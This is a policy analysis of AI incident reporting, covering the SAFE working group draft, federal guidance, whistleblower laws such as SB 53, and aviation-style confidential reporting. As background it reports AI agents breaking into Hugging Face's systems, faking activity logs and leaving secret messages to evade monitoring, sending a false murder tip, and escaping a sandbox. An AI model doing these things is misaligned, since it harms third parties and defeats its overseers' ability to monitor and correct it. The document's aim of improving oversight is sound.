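SAFE began as a response to the break-ins of July 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Hugging Face, one of the victims, as a co-author of the draft, along with Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA and Red Hat. These companies belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which formed a week before the draft came out on August 4. The alliance already had more than 120 members, including Capital One and Visa, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*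 (2026).

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes three events that members would have to report:

- An AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorization.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorization.

Members would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a company would still have to report a break-in that happened because it thought a test was a simulation. This rule would cover the break-ins during Anthropic's tests.

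The false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police is harder to classify. The model filled in a web form, so it did not break into a system, take confidential data or probe a target. The tip could have misled a murder investigation, but it matches none of the three events. SAFE is mainly for security incidents, but an agent can also do harm through channels open to everyone.

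The draft also sets deadlines, one of which comes from Cybersecurity Dive:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the affected organizations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers if there is a credible exposure of data |
| 4 business days | Sends SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where security, the law and the investigation allow |
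| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs |

If the four-day limit runs from when a company notices an incident, Anthropic would have met it in July, but OpenAI would have missed it after the Medicare breach. No deadline would have sped up the Philadelphia case much, because most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip.

The 30-day report makes SAFE much less confidential than NASA's system. A pilot's name never becomes public, but a SAFE member would normally publish its own account within a month. A company would have a few weeks to investigate privately, and the exchange would then combine its case with others to find recurring failures. The Linux Foundation expects this to lead to tests, detection rules and recommended settings that other organizations could adopt.

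### Flight recorders for agents

Members would have to preserve evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's steps and tool use, and its permissions and credentials. NVIDIA's Justin Boitano told Axios that the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, can act as the flight recorder because it has access to everything the agent does. Collecting such records on a large scale is practical. SiliconANGLE reports that Uber has given the alliance a system that reconstructs the chain of causes behind an agent's actions, and that Uber runs it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.

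Boitano described SAFE as modeled on NASA's reporting system, but NASA relies on written accounts from pilots and other workers, not on recorder data, which is used in accident investigations and the airlines' own flight data programs. The Linux Foundation similarly describes NASA's system as a way to respond to accidents, although the system's protections exclude accidents.

The confusion matters because a harness would not record why an engineer left a connection open, or that managers had accepted the same shortcut before. The draft's reviews do cover human operations, so SAFE's analysts could ask about this, but they would depend on the company to answer honestly. The draft requires the company, not the engineer, to report.

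### Reporting without a safe harbor

SAFE gives companies no formal protection in return for what they disclose. TinyFish points out in *flight recorders without immunity*, a company newsletter, that under the draft "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". Anyone who sued a member could therefore obtain the evidence it had preserved for SAFE. TinyFish expects companies to withhold information as a result.

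This helps victims, because a company whose server an agent had attacked could obtain a complete log that the developer might otherwise have deleted. But the developer's analysis of what went wrong would also be exposed, unless an existing privilege covered it. SAFE can't create a privilege like the one hospitals have, because only legislatures and courts can.

The alliance is counting on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. This is weak evidence, because NVIDIA helped draft the proposal and no member had yet needed to report anything. Sharing news of an attack is also less embarrassing for a company than admitting that its own agent attacked someone.

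### Who would hold the reports

Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who flew through a corner of restricted airspace, argues in CircleID that SAFE copies aviation's reporting system but leaves out the most important part. Accascina says pilots trust NASA because it is public, has no power to punish them and sells nothing. The participating organizations would run SAFE, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

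Accascina also worries about who decides what counts as an incident. The members would settle the categories and procedures during a pilot phase, and countries and institutions that joined later would have to accept them. Accascina's precedent is the management of internet names and addresses, which passed largely to a private body after 1998. In Accascina's account, that body lacked international legitimacy until 2016.

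The draft answers part of this criticism by recommending independent governance in which no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. In September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, and NVIDIA stepped back so that no single vendor would steer it, according to Techzine. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists SAFE among the alliance's active projects. After the move, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments.

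A reporting system can have a neutral home without having an independent body to receive reports. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026) notes that reports would go to the alliance itself, and that the principle of removing identifying details did not yet have a working procedure. CIRAS in British rail and CHIRP in shipping both receive reports without being government agencies. SAFE could follow their example by putting its analysts in a separate organization and forbidding them to show raw reports to members.

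Accascina proposes a more modest remedy than the criticism suggests. International bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations would help write the categories and distribute the lessons, but would not see confidential reports. Reports would stay confidential and lessons would be public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. The company involved could correct errors but could not decide alone whether publication was safe. This would address the concerns about legitimacy and secrecy, but an organization run by a company's peers would still hold its report.

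Justin Philip Flores, a reader of the article, raised a more basic objection, asking what SAFE could offer without two advantages that aviation has. Pilots report partly because it earns them limited immunity, which lawmakers are unlikely to offer AI companies after the summer's break-ins. Controllers can also see an aircraft stray without anyone reporting it, whereas the public learned of most AI incidents only when the developers chose to disclose them. Accascina conceded that this was a good point but replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record where none existed.

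SAFE could reduce the visibility problem if the right organizations joined. Flores cites an escape by one of Alibaba's agents, which a cloud firewall caught before the team training the agent understood what had happened. The draft invites cloud and tool providers to take part, and they could play a role similar to the controller's. Victims such as Hugging Face can also report what happened to them.

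The biggest gap is the absence of major developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance when the draft came out, although their agents caused the best-known incidents, and they are planning their own standards body. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reports that in September OpenAI also introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents. If the developers stay outside SAFE, it could collect a victim's account of a break-in but would have no right to the log showing how it happened.

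### The federal definitions and notification steps

In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA released voluntary practices that Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes as the most detailed federal guidance on securing the environments in which companies test AI models. The agencies define incidents more broadly than SAFE does. Their definition of a control incident requires a significant breach of the operator's limits, but those limits can be implicit. Their examples include contacting outsiders and making payments without authorization.

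Under this definition, the Philadelphia tip could count even though Anthropic had never told the model not to submit forms, but people could dispute whether one message that went to spam was "significant". The agencies also distinguish control incidents, where an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system is the target. An incident can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into a company's computer systems.

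Under the agencies' definition of a near miss, the engineer who left a test connected to the internet would have had one to report even if the agent had never used the connection. The agencies can also count as an incident what SAFE's members would call a near miss. In May, for example, an OpenAI agent reached the internet without permission. That fits the agencies' definition of a control incident if the action was significant. Under SAFE's draft, it would be a near miss at most, unless the agent also entered someone else's system or exposed confidential data. If two companies had the same record for a month, one could report several incidents and the other none because they followed different definitions.

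Under the last three of the ten practices, a developer should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Part of the preparation should happen well before an incident. Developers should decide how to score an incident's severity, rehearse how they would report one, and open a channel through which outsiders can contact them. Such a channel would have given the Wikimedia Foundation, for example, somewhere to report the unauthorized edits it found.

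This kind of guidance can't waive penalties or keep documents out of court. It doesn't impose penalties either, but the White House task force's warning against delayed disclosure may make developers reluctant to ignore it. GovAI and the research center CSET would go further by combining confidential reporting with legal duties.

### What frontier developers already share

The Frontier Model Forum's channel is the only one of the four through which companies already exchange information. Its members share three kinds:

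- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that someone could exploit, such as a way to talk a model out of its safeguards.
- **Threats** are attempts to steal or manipulate a model.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking.

These categories suit warnings about models and attackers better than admissions of a company's own mistakes. A member could report that its agent was good at breaking into servers, but a habit of leaving tests connected to the internet is not clearly a flaw in a model, a threat to one or a capability. The Frontier Model Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting and keeps this work separate from it. It warns governments against rules that would accidentally make sharing a warning trigger a legal duty to report. Under such rules, a developer might hesitate to warn a rival about a new attack.

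The Forum's May 2026 presentation to NIST's workshop gives no figures for what members have exchanged, so outsiders can't tell how useful the channel is. OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to the Forum in July, but Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI's public announcement. This is at most weak evidence against the channel, because OpenAI had identified its own agents as the attackers only a day before the announcement. The planned AI-ISAC would add a route for sharing threat information with the government.

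The Forum also advises against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Anthropic later withdrew part of its July explanation, which supports this advice, but OpenAI's late notice of the Medicare breach shows the drawback of waiting. SAFE's staged deadlines are a sensible compromise if the first report only has to state what happened and whom it affected, and the causes can be reported later.

### Singapore's pilot for the users of AI

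Most of these arrangements depend on developers to report incidents. On October 28 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot that would also collect reports of failures and near misses from governments, businesses and other organizations that use AI. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), Wong reasoned that these organizations experience incidents that developers' reports may miss. He cited aviation's reviews of incidents and near misses as a precedent.

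Evidence from aviation supports collecting reports from several groups. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that people report 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife in the United States. Most of those reports reach the FAA through one main system, but at least ten others contribute. Staff of the FAA's air traffic organization supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that other sources had also reported. AI failures are probably harder to notice than a bird hitting an engine, so reports from a second source may be even more useful for AI.

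Countries that joined the pilot would start by agreeing on incident categories and what details to record. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange reports, and test the process before deciding whether to expand it. Smaller groups of interested countries could go first. Wong wants the exchange to respect security and commercial secrets, but has not said which body would receive the reports or offered protection to the people and companies that report.

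Those gaps would be harder to fill across borders. Singapore could promise not to penalize a local bank that reported a failure, but it could not stop a foreign regulator from acting on the same information. The participants could avoid much of this problem by removing names before sending a report abroad, although an unusual failure might still identify the company.

Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting where Wong made the proposal, promised talks among experts from interested countries, but their statement did not accept the pilot or set a timetable. The experts would have to choose a definition of an incident early on. The definitions already published in SAFE and by the US agencies differ on whether Philadelphia's false tip was an incident.

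## Confidential channels for employees of AI developers

A safety report describes a problem so that somebody can fix it, while whistleblowing alleges wrongdoing or concealment. Both may concern the same test. An employee who writes "we aren't monitoring our tests properly" is making a safety report, but one who writes "executives knew we weren't monitoring our tests and ran them anyway" is blowing the whistle. The author of a safety report mainly needs a competent reader and protection from blame. A whistleblower needs a channel that bypasses the people accused, because they may control both the fix and the whistleblower's job.

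A concern can turn from a safety report into whistleblowing when managers ignore it. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned top executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* story. This was still an ordinary safety report, and the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a passage of the story in which the employees said that the company added no security protocols. Their complaint was now also about the executives' decision, and after the attack they took it to a newspaper.

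OpenAI replied that it has dedicated internal channels for safety concerns and takes each concern seriously, according to DoNews' Yang Liang (2026). It is unclear from the published accounts whether the two employees used those channels. Their emails, unlike the May warning about an agent's message board, reached people with the power to act, so clearer rules on whom to tell would not have been enough.

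### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower law usually protects people who report illegal conduct. *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025), by the legal research group LawAI, explains that California's general law, for example, protects employees who report a violation of a law or regulation to a government agency or within their company. Running a powerful agent with weak monitoring may be dangerous without being illegal, so an engineer who correctly reports the danger could still have no protection. LawAI pointed to a broader standard in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

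Contracts could also keep AI employees quiet. In May 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. Whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, and OpenAI has since removed the policy, according to The Information.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. The signatories wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid employees from criticizing them over risks. They also wanted companies to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert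 organization, and not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed. California has since adopted some of these proposals, but not the independent organization or explicit protection for going public.

### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) presents the law's employee protections as a response to concerns from employees at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

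According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee who reports a legal violation, including a company's failure to report a serious incident as SB 53 requires. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. That term might include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team, and a court may have to decide.

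The danger also has to be very large. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
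- evade the control of its developer or user.

LawAI calls the 50-person threshold unprecedented and notes that New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. The definition also excludes lawful federal activity. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that such activity can still be deadly, citing the atomic tests in Nevada.

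The engineer who left a test connected to the internet did so to meet a Friday deadline. A colleague who wanted to warn the state about this habit would have to argue that it could lead to a billion-dollar cyberattack, which is hard to judge in advance. The case would be simpler if the company's published safety framework promised to isolate such tests, because a large developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53, and any employee can report that. The protection therefore depends partly on what the company chose to promise, and a vague framework gives employees less to report.

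A covered employee can take either kind of concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. If the company retaliates and the employee sues, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report, according to the text on FindLaw. The state labor commissioner can fine a company $10,000 per violation, which would hardly deter a developer with billions in revenue, but the employee can also seek damages and a court order.

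Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. They must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except any officer or director accused in the report. Hospital staff often stopped reporting because they heard nothing back, so the monthly update may prove as useful as the anonymity.

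### Europe's reporting tool and a stalled American bill

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a model's provider can report anonymously in any EU language, and a secure inbox lets the office ask them questions without learning who they are. Anonymous reporting usually prevents such questions. The office promises to say within 14 working days whether it can handle a case and to report on follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

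The tool accepts reports of possible violations and of other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. That scope is much broader than SB 53's, but the law doesn't necessarily protect everyone who submits a report. From August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive was due to protect people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. The directive can also cover people who go public after other channels fail. The AI Office began enforcing the Act the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An engineer in San Francisco could send the office a warning but probably couldn't rely on European law for protection against being fired.

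The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would forbid companies from retaliating against employees who tell the federal government about AI security lapses, according to MeriTalk. The bill had six cosponsors from both parties but was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter.

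The events of that summer did not make whistleblower protection a priority, even for groups that want AI regulation. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act, but they listed whistleblower protections among measures that deserve attention rather than among their minimum demands.

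### Company policies and the warnings of 2026

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and revised it in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) says the revised version protects employees' rights to raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized the earlier version for offering few specific guarantees and for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

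Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that supports insiders, called this a meaningful step and promised to evaluate both companies' policies in depth. It said that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments. Google said in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that its code of conduct was public and that several internal policies covered whistleblowing. According to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Alibaba's code of ethics promises not to retaliate against employees who report breaches of laws, the code or related policies to its compliance officer. The promise does not cover reports of dangers that breach none of these rules.

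A published policy doesn't show how a company treats the people who use it, and the best-known employee warnings of 2026 reached the public in other ways. Jacob Coxon announced on X on September 9 that he had quit Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, 2026). David Robinson left OpenAI and criticized its culture in an essay calling for safety measures like those for nuclear power (630 KHOW, *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken*, 2026). In November, more than two dozen sources spoke to Mills for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026).

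This pattern shows that people with serious worries chose to resign, write essays or talk to reporters. It doesn't prove that internal channels fail, because outsiders rarely hear about concerns that a company quietly fixes. Resigning can draw attention to a general fear of extinction, but it is a poor way to get a particular test environment fixed.

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers around October 1 may have made its employees more cautious. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*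 (2026).

OpenAI has not published specifics, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the researchers wrote in a public letter that the firings were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. The researchers have a grievance, but the effect they describe is plausible, given how the Dutch prosecution discouraged air traffic controllers from reporting. Employees who can't tell what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to say nothing to outsiders.

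### Small teams, secrets, contractors and mistakes

Anonymity offers little protection when only five people saw a test. A useful report would describe what the agent did and when, and a manager could work out from those details who wrote it. LawAI thinks companies can probably identify who wrote many of these reports, and notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. The body that receives a report could make this harder by asking the company about all its tests that month instead of only the one in the report. That takes longer, so if the danger is urgent, the person reporting it may have to choose between a faster response and a better chance of staying anonymous.

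Trade secrets raise a similar problem. SB 53 stops developers from using contracts to block the reports the law protects, but other disclosures could still breach a confidentiality agreement. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows people to disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but this again leaves out dangers that are legal.

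Some details could also help an attacker, such as how an agent got past a safeguard. An engineer can often leave those out and still report, for example, that nobody was watching the test. But the company may disagree about what was safe to share. Mikita Balesni, another of the fired OpenAI researchers, had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the researchers' letter. An outside body should agree with developers in advance on what employees may send and how the body will store it.

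Contractors may see the problem first. Staff at Irregular, which built the tests for Anthropic, might have been the first to notice an open connection. SB 53 does not protect contractors or firms that evaluate models, even though developers often rely on them for safety work. The EU tool is open to contractors and suppliers, according to AIWI.

Some reports will be wrong. An engineer might see an agent attack what looks like a real company's server and learn later that it was a copy inside the test. SB 53 protects employees who make an honest mistake if they had "reasonable cause" to believe the report. The anonymous internal channel requires only good faith, so an employee may use it to report a sincere hunch. But if the company works out who they are and fires them, they may have no claim under SB 53. The law professor Lawrence Lessig argues that a good faith standard would be simpler for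 employees, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*. That seems right for safety reports, since a mistaken one usually just wastes some time on checking. But an accusation of concealment can damage a colleague's career, so whoever receives it should check the facts before naming anyone.

### Who should receive the reports

| | Internal hotline | Regulator | Independent third party |
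|---|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Stop a test the same day | Investigate, and penalize violations | Question the company and compare reports from several developers |
| Who may learn the author's name | Managers, if the details give it away | Agency staff | The third party's staff |
| Does SB 53 protect the author? | Yes, within its limits | Yes, within its limits | Not unless another law applies |
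| Main weakness | May answer to the people it has to investigate | May lack expertise, or power over legal conduct | Can't compel anyone to act |

LawAI points out that California's attorney general can receive a warning about a catastrophic risk but has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. The office also needs staff who can understand the warning. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, report that it was hiring an AI expert, and they want it to set up secure, anonymous channels. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, but LawAI found no requirement that the office keep those employees' identities confidential.

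An independent body could put AI employees' concerns to their company and return its answer without revealing who raised them, as CIRAS does for British rail workers. It could also notice if engineers at three developers described the same shortcut, which no single company's hotline would show. No such body exists yet for AI. SB 53's list of protected recipients leaves out private organizations, including evaluators such as METR, so legislators would need to add such a body to the list before employees could safely use it.

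The body would also need a way to handle companies that ignore it, such as the deadlines used in vulnerability disclosure. If the two OpenAI employees had sent their warning to such a body, it could have given the company a short period to fix the monitoring or explain why the tests were safe. If the company had done neither, the body could have passed the case to a regulator with the employees' consent. The regulator would then have had a dated warning and the company's response before the attack on Hugging Face, though it could have stopped the tests only if the law gave it that power.

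## Combining confidential reports with mandatory disclosure

The EU's aviation Regulation 376/2014, in force since November 2015, combines a duty to report with a promise of confidentiality, much as Denmark did in 2001. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain other staff have 72 hours to report any event on a published list of events that may pose a significant safety risk. They usually tell their employer, which then has 72 hours to tell the national authority. Other people may report too, and anyone may report an event that isn't on the list.

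If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send the authority a preliminary analysis within 30 days of the original report and normally a final one within three months. National databases must not include the names of the people involved. Authorities must not use the reports to assign blame, and employers must not punish staff for what they reported. Governments must not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach of the law that they know about only from a report, unless their criminal law requires it. The protection from punishment does not cover willful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

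The regulation hides individuals but not companies. The authority knows which airline sent a report and can check what that airline did about it.

### Why accidents go to separate investigators

A different law, Regulation 996/2010, covers accidents and "serious incidents", meaning events that nearly became accidents. Each EU country must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator. Investigators can question witnesses and take control of wreckage and flight recorders. They publish a final report, within 12 months if possible, that explains the causes without naming individuals or assigning blame. Anyone who receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to say what they will do about it or explain why they won't act.

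After a crash, relatives and passengers need an explanation that a de-identified bulletin can't give them. The regulator may also have contributed to the crash, as the FAA did with TWA Flight 514 by leaving confusing approach terminology in place. A body that depends on people's goodwill for its reports is also poorly suited to demanding evidence from them.

AI has no such investigator. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in came closest, but OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. An aviation investigator would have set the scope of the inquiry and could have gone back to May, when an OpenAI team first saw an agent reach the internet without permission.

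### What AI developers must report

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm |
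| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, police or another suitable authority | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Secrecy | Exempt from the state public records law; yearly anonymized summaries from 2027 | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

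California's law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk, which has the same 50-person or billion-dollar threshold as in the law's whistleblower rules, materializes and does harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
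4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta report that both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as California. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It also covered a model acting without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the definition into line with California's and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York's reports will go to a new office in the state's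 Department of Financial Services.

The EU's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, adds serious cybersecurity breaches and gives companies five days to report them.

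A separate EU reporting duty covers high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that this duty formally began on August 2, 2026, but that the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the underlying rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. A company that builds such a system on its own general-purpose model will report to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

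### The Hugging Face break-in under each definition

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The first three kinds of incident don't fit, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far from catastrophic. The fourth is closer, because OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving a developer to evade monitoring. The test was meant to measure hacking, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply. But the state would still have had to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses.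 Snow's conclusion is defensible, though a cautious developer could reasonably have filed a report.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. He seems to be right, because SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behavior, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has called for a stronger SB 53 since the break-in.

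In Europe, it is unclear whether the break-in had to be reported. The Act's definition arguably excludes it, as Fischer and Presta note. European Commission guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. OpenAI reported the break-in anyway, and the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

Other developers could conclude that they are better off not reporting doubtful cases. The AI Office could fairly respond that if a regulator accepts reports with little information, it will keep getting them. Aviation largely avoids this disincentive to report by forbidding authorities to use a report to assign blame, a protection the AI Act lacks.

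The break-in easily meets the definition of a control incident in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which doesn't require outside harm. This is the American definition that best fits the event, but the practices are voluntary, so they create no duty to report it. The state laws that do require reporting probably don't cover it.

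An aviation-style rule would have mattered most in May, if its list of reportable events had included an agent reaching the internet without permission. The team that saw the incident would have had 72 hours to report it, and OpenAI another 72 hours to tell the authority. The authority would have known by early June, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It might still have missed the incident's significance, as OpenAI's own leaders did, but the company would have had to send it an analysis before the attack began.

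### The White House demand

On October 9, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that reporting was "not optional", after Anthropic admitted that a model had submitted visa applications to the State Department. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the full statement, under which companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, repair any harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and adopt safeguards against a repeat. The task force also told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the affected organizations and the public.

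The statement cites no law that gives the task force this power. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with frontier developers, the accord that six companies signed in September and that President Trump has called "morally binding". But the demand applies to every AI company, including those that never signed. The statement doesn't define an incident or mention near misses, and Curi and colleagues found no explanation of how the government would enforce the demand.

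The White House also demanded the reports before it had a system for receiving them. Days later it put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of designing one, according to Hoefer. The task force's charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

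The government has some indirect leverage. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the task force, and the commission can pursue companies that conceal known dangers or make false claims about their safeguards. A developer that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one might face such a case. But a company that fears this, and has orders to inform the public and the police, has little reason to volunteer an embarrassing near miss.

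### What investors learn

General disclosure laws fill little of the gap. In *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) write that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. State laws require notice when certain personal data leaks. A company that sees alarming behavior in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed.

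Even an event that seriously hurts someone may not affect a large company's share price, and companies without public investors generally don't file these reports. Anthropic would have to file them if it went ahead with its plan to sell shares to the public, but the reports would still cover only what matters to investors.

### Two designs for a combined system

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a brief from the research center CSET, proposed three reporting channels. Organizations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could voluntarily report others, and the public, journalists and watchdogs could submit what they found. Reports from all three channels would use the same basic categories and go to bodies outside the company involved. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents.

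Dixon and Frase based their case for common categories partly on the two public databases that were collecting AI incidents at the time. One had 547 incidents and the other more than 1,100 entries, but they defined and classified harm differently, so researchers couldn't easily combine or compare them. Dixon and Frase also concluded that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

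GovAI's September 2026 brief is narrower and more demanding. It concerns frontier developers, and would make them report near misses as well as incidents that occur during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends:

- independent investigations of serious incidents and serious near misses
- better ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it
- rules on what data developers must preserve
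- trials of safe harbors for early and candid reports
- plans to fix each failure, with checks that the developer carried them out and shared the lessons.

The CSET plan would cover more kinds of harm, but its general definition of an incident requires that somebody was harmed, so the May warning at OpenAI would not have counted. GovAI's plan would cover that warning but would do less for a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system. The two plans could work together, with frontier developers required to report and open channels available to everyone else.

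A regulator usually can't tell when a company has failed to report a near miss, because there is no victim to complain and no damage to find. Compulsory reporting therefore needs two of GovAI's other recommendations. A safe harbor gives the company a reason to report, and preserved logs give a later auditor a chance of catching it if it doesn't. Europe's aviation rules similarly combine a legal duty to report with protection from punishment.

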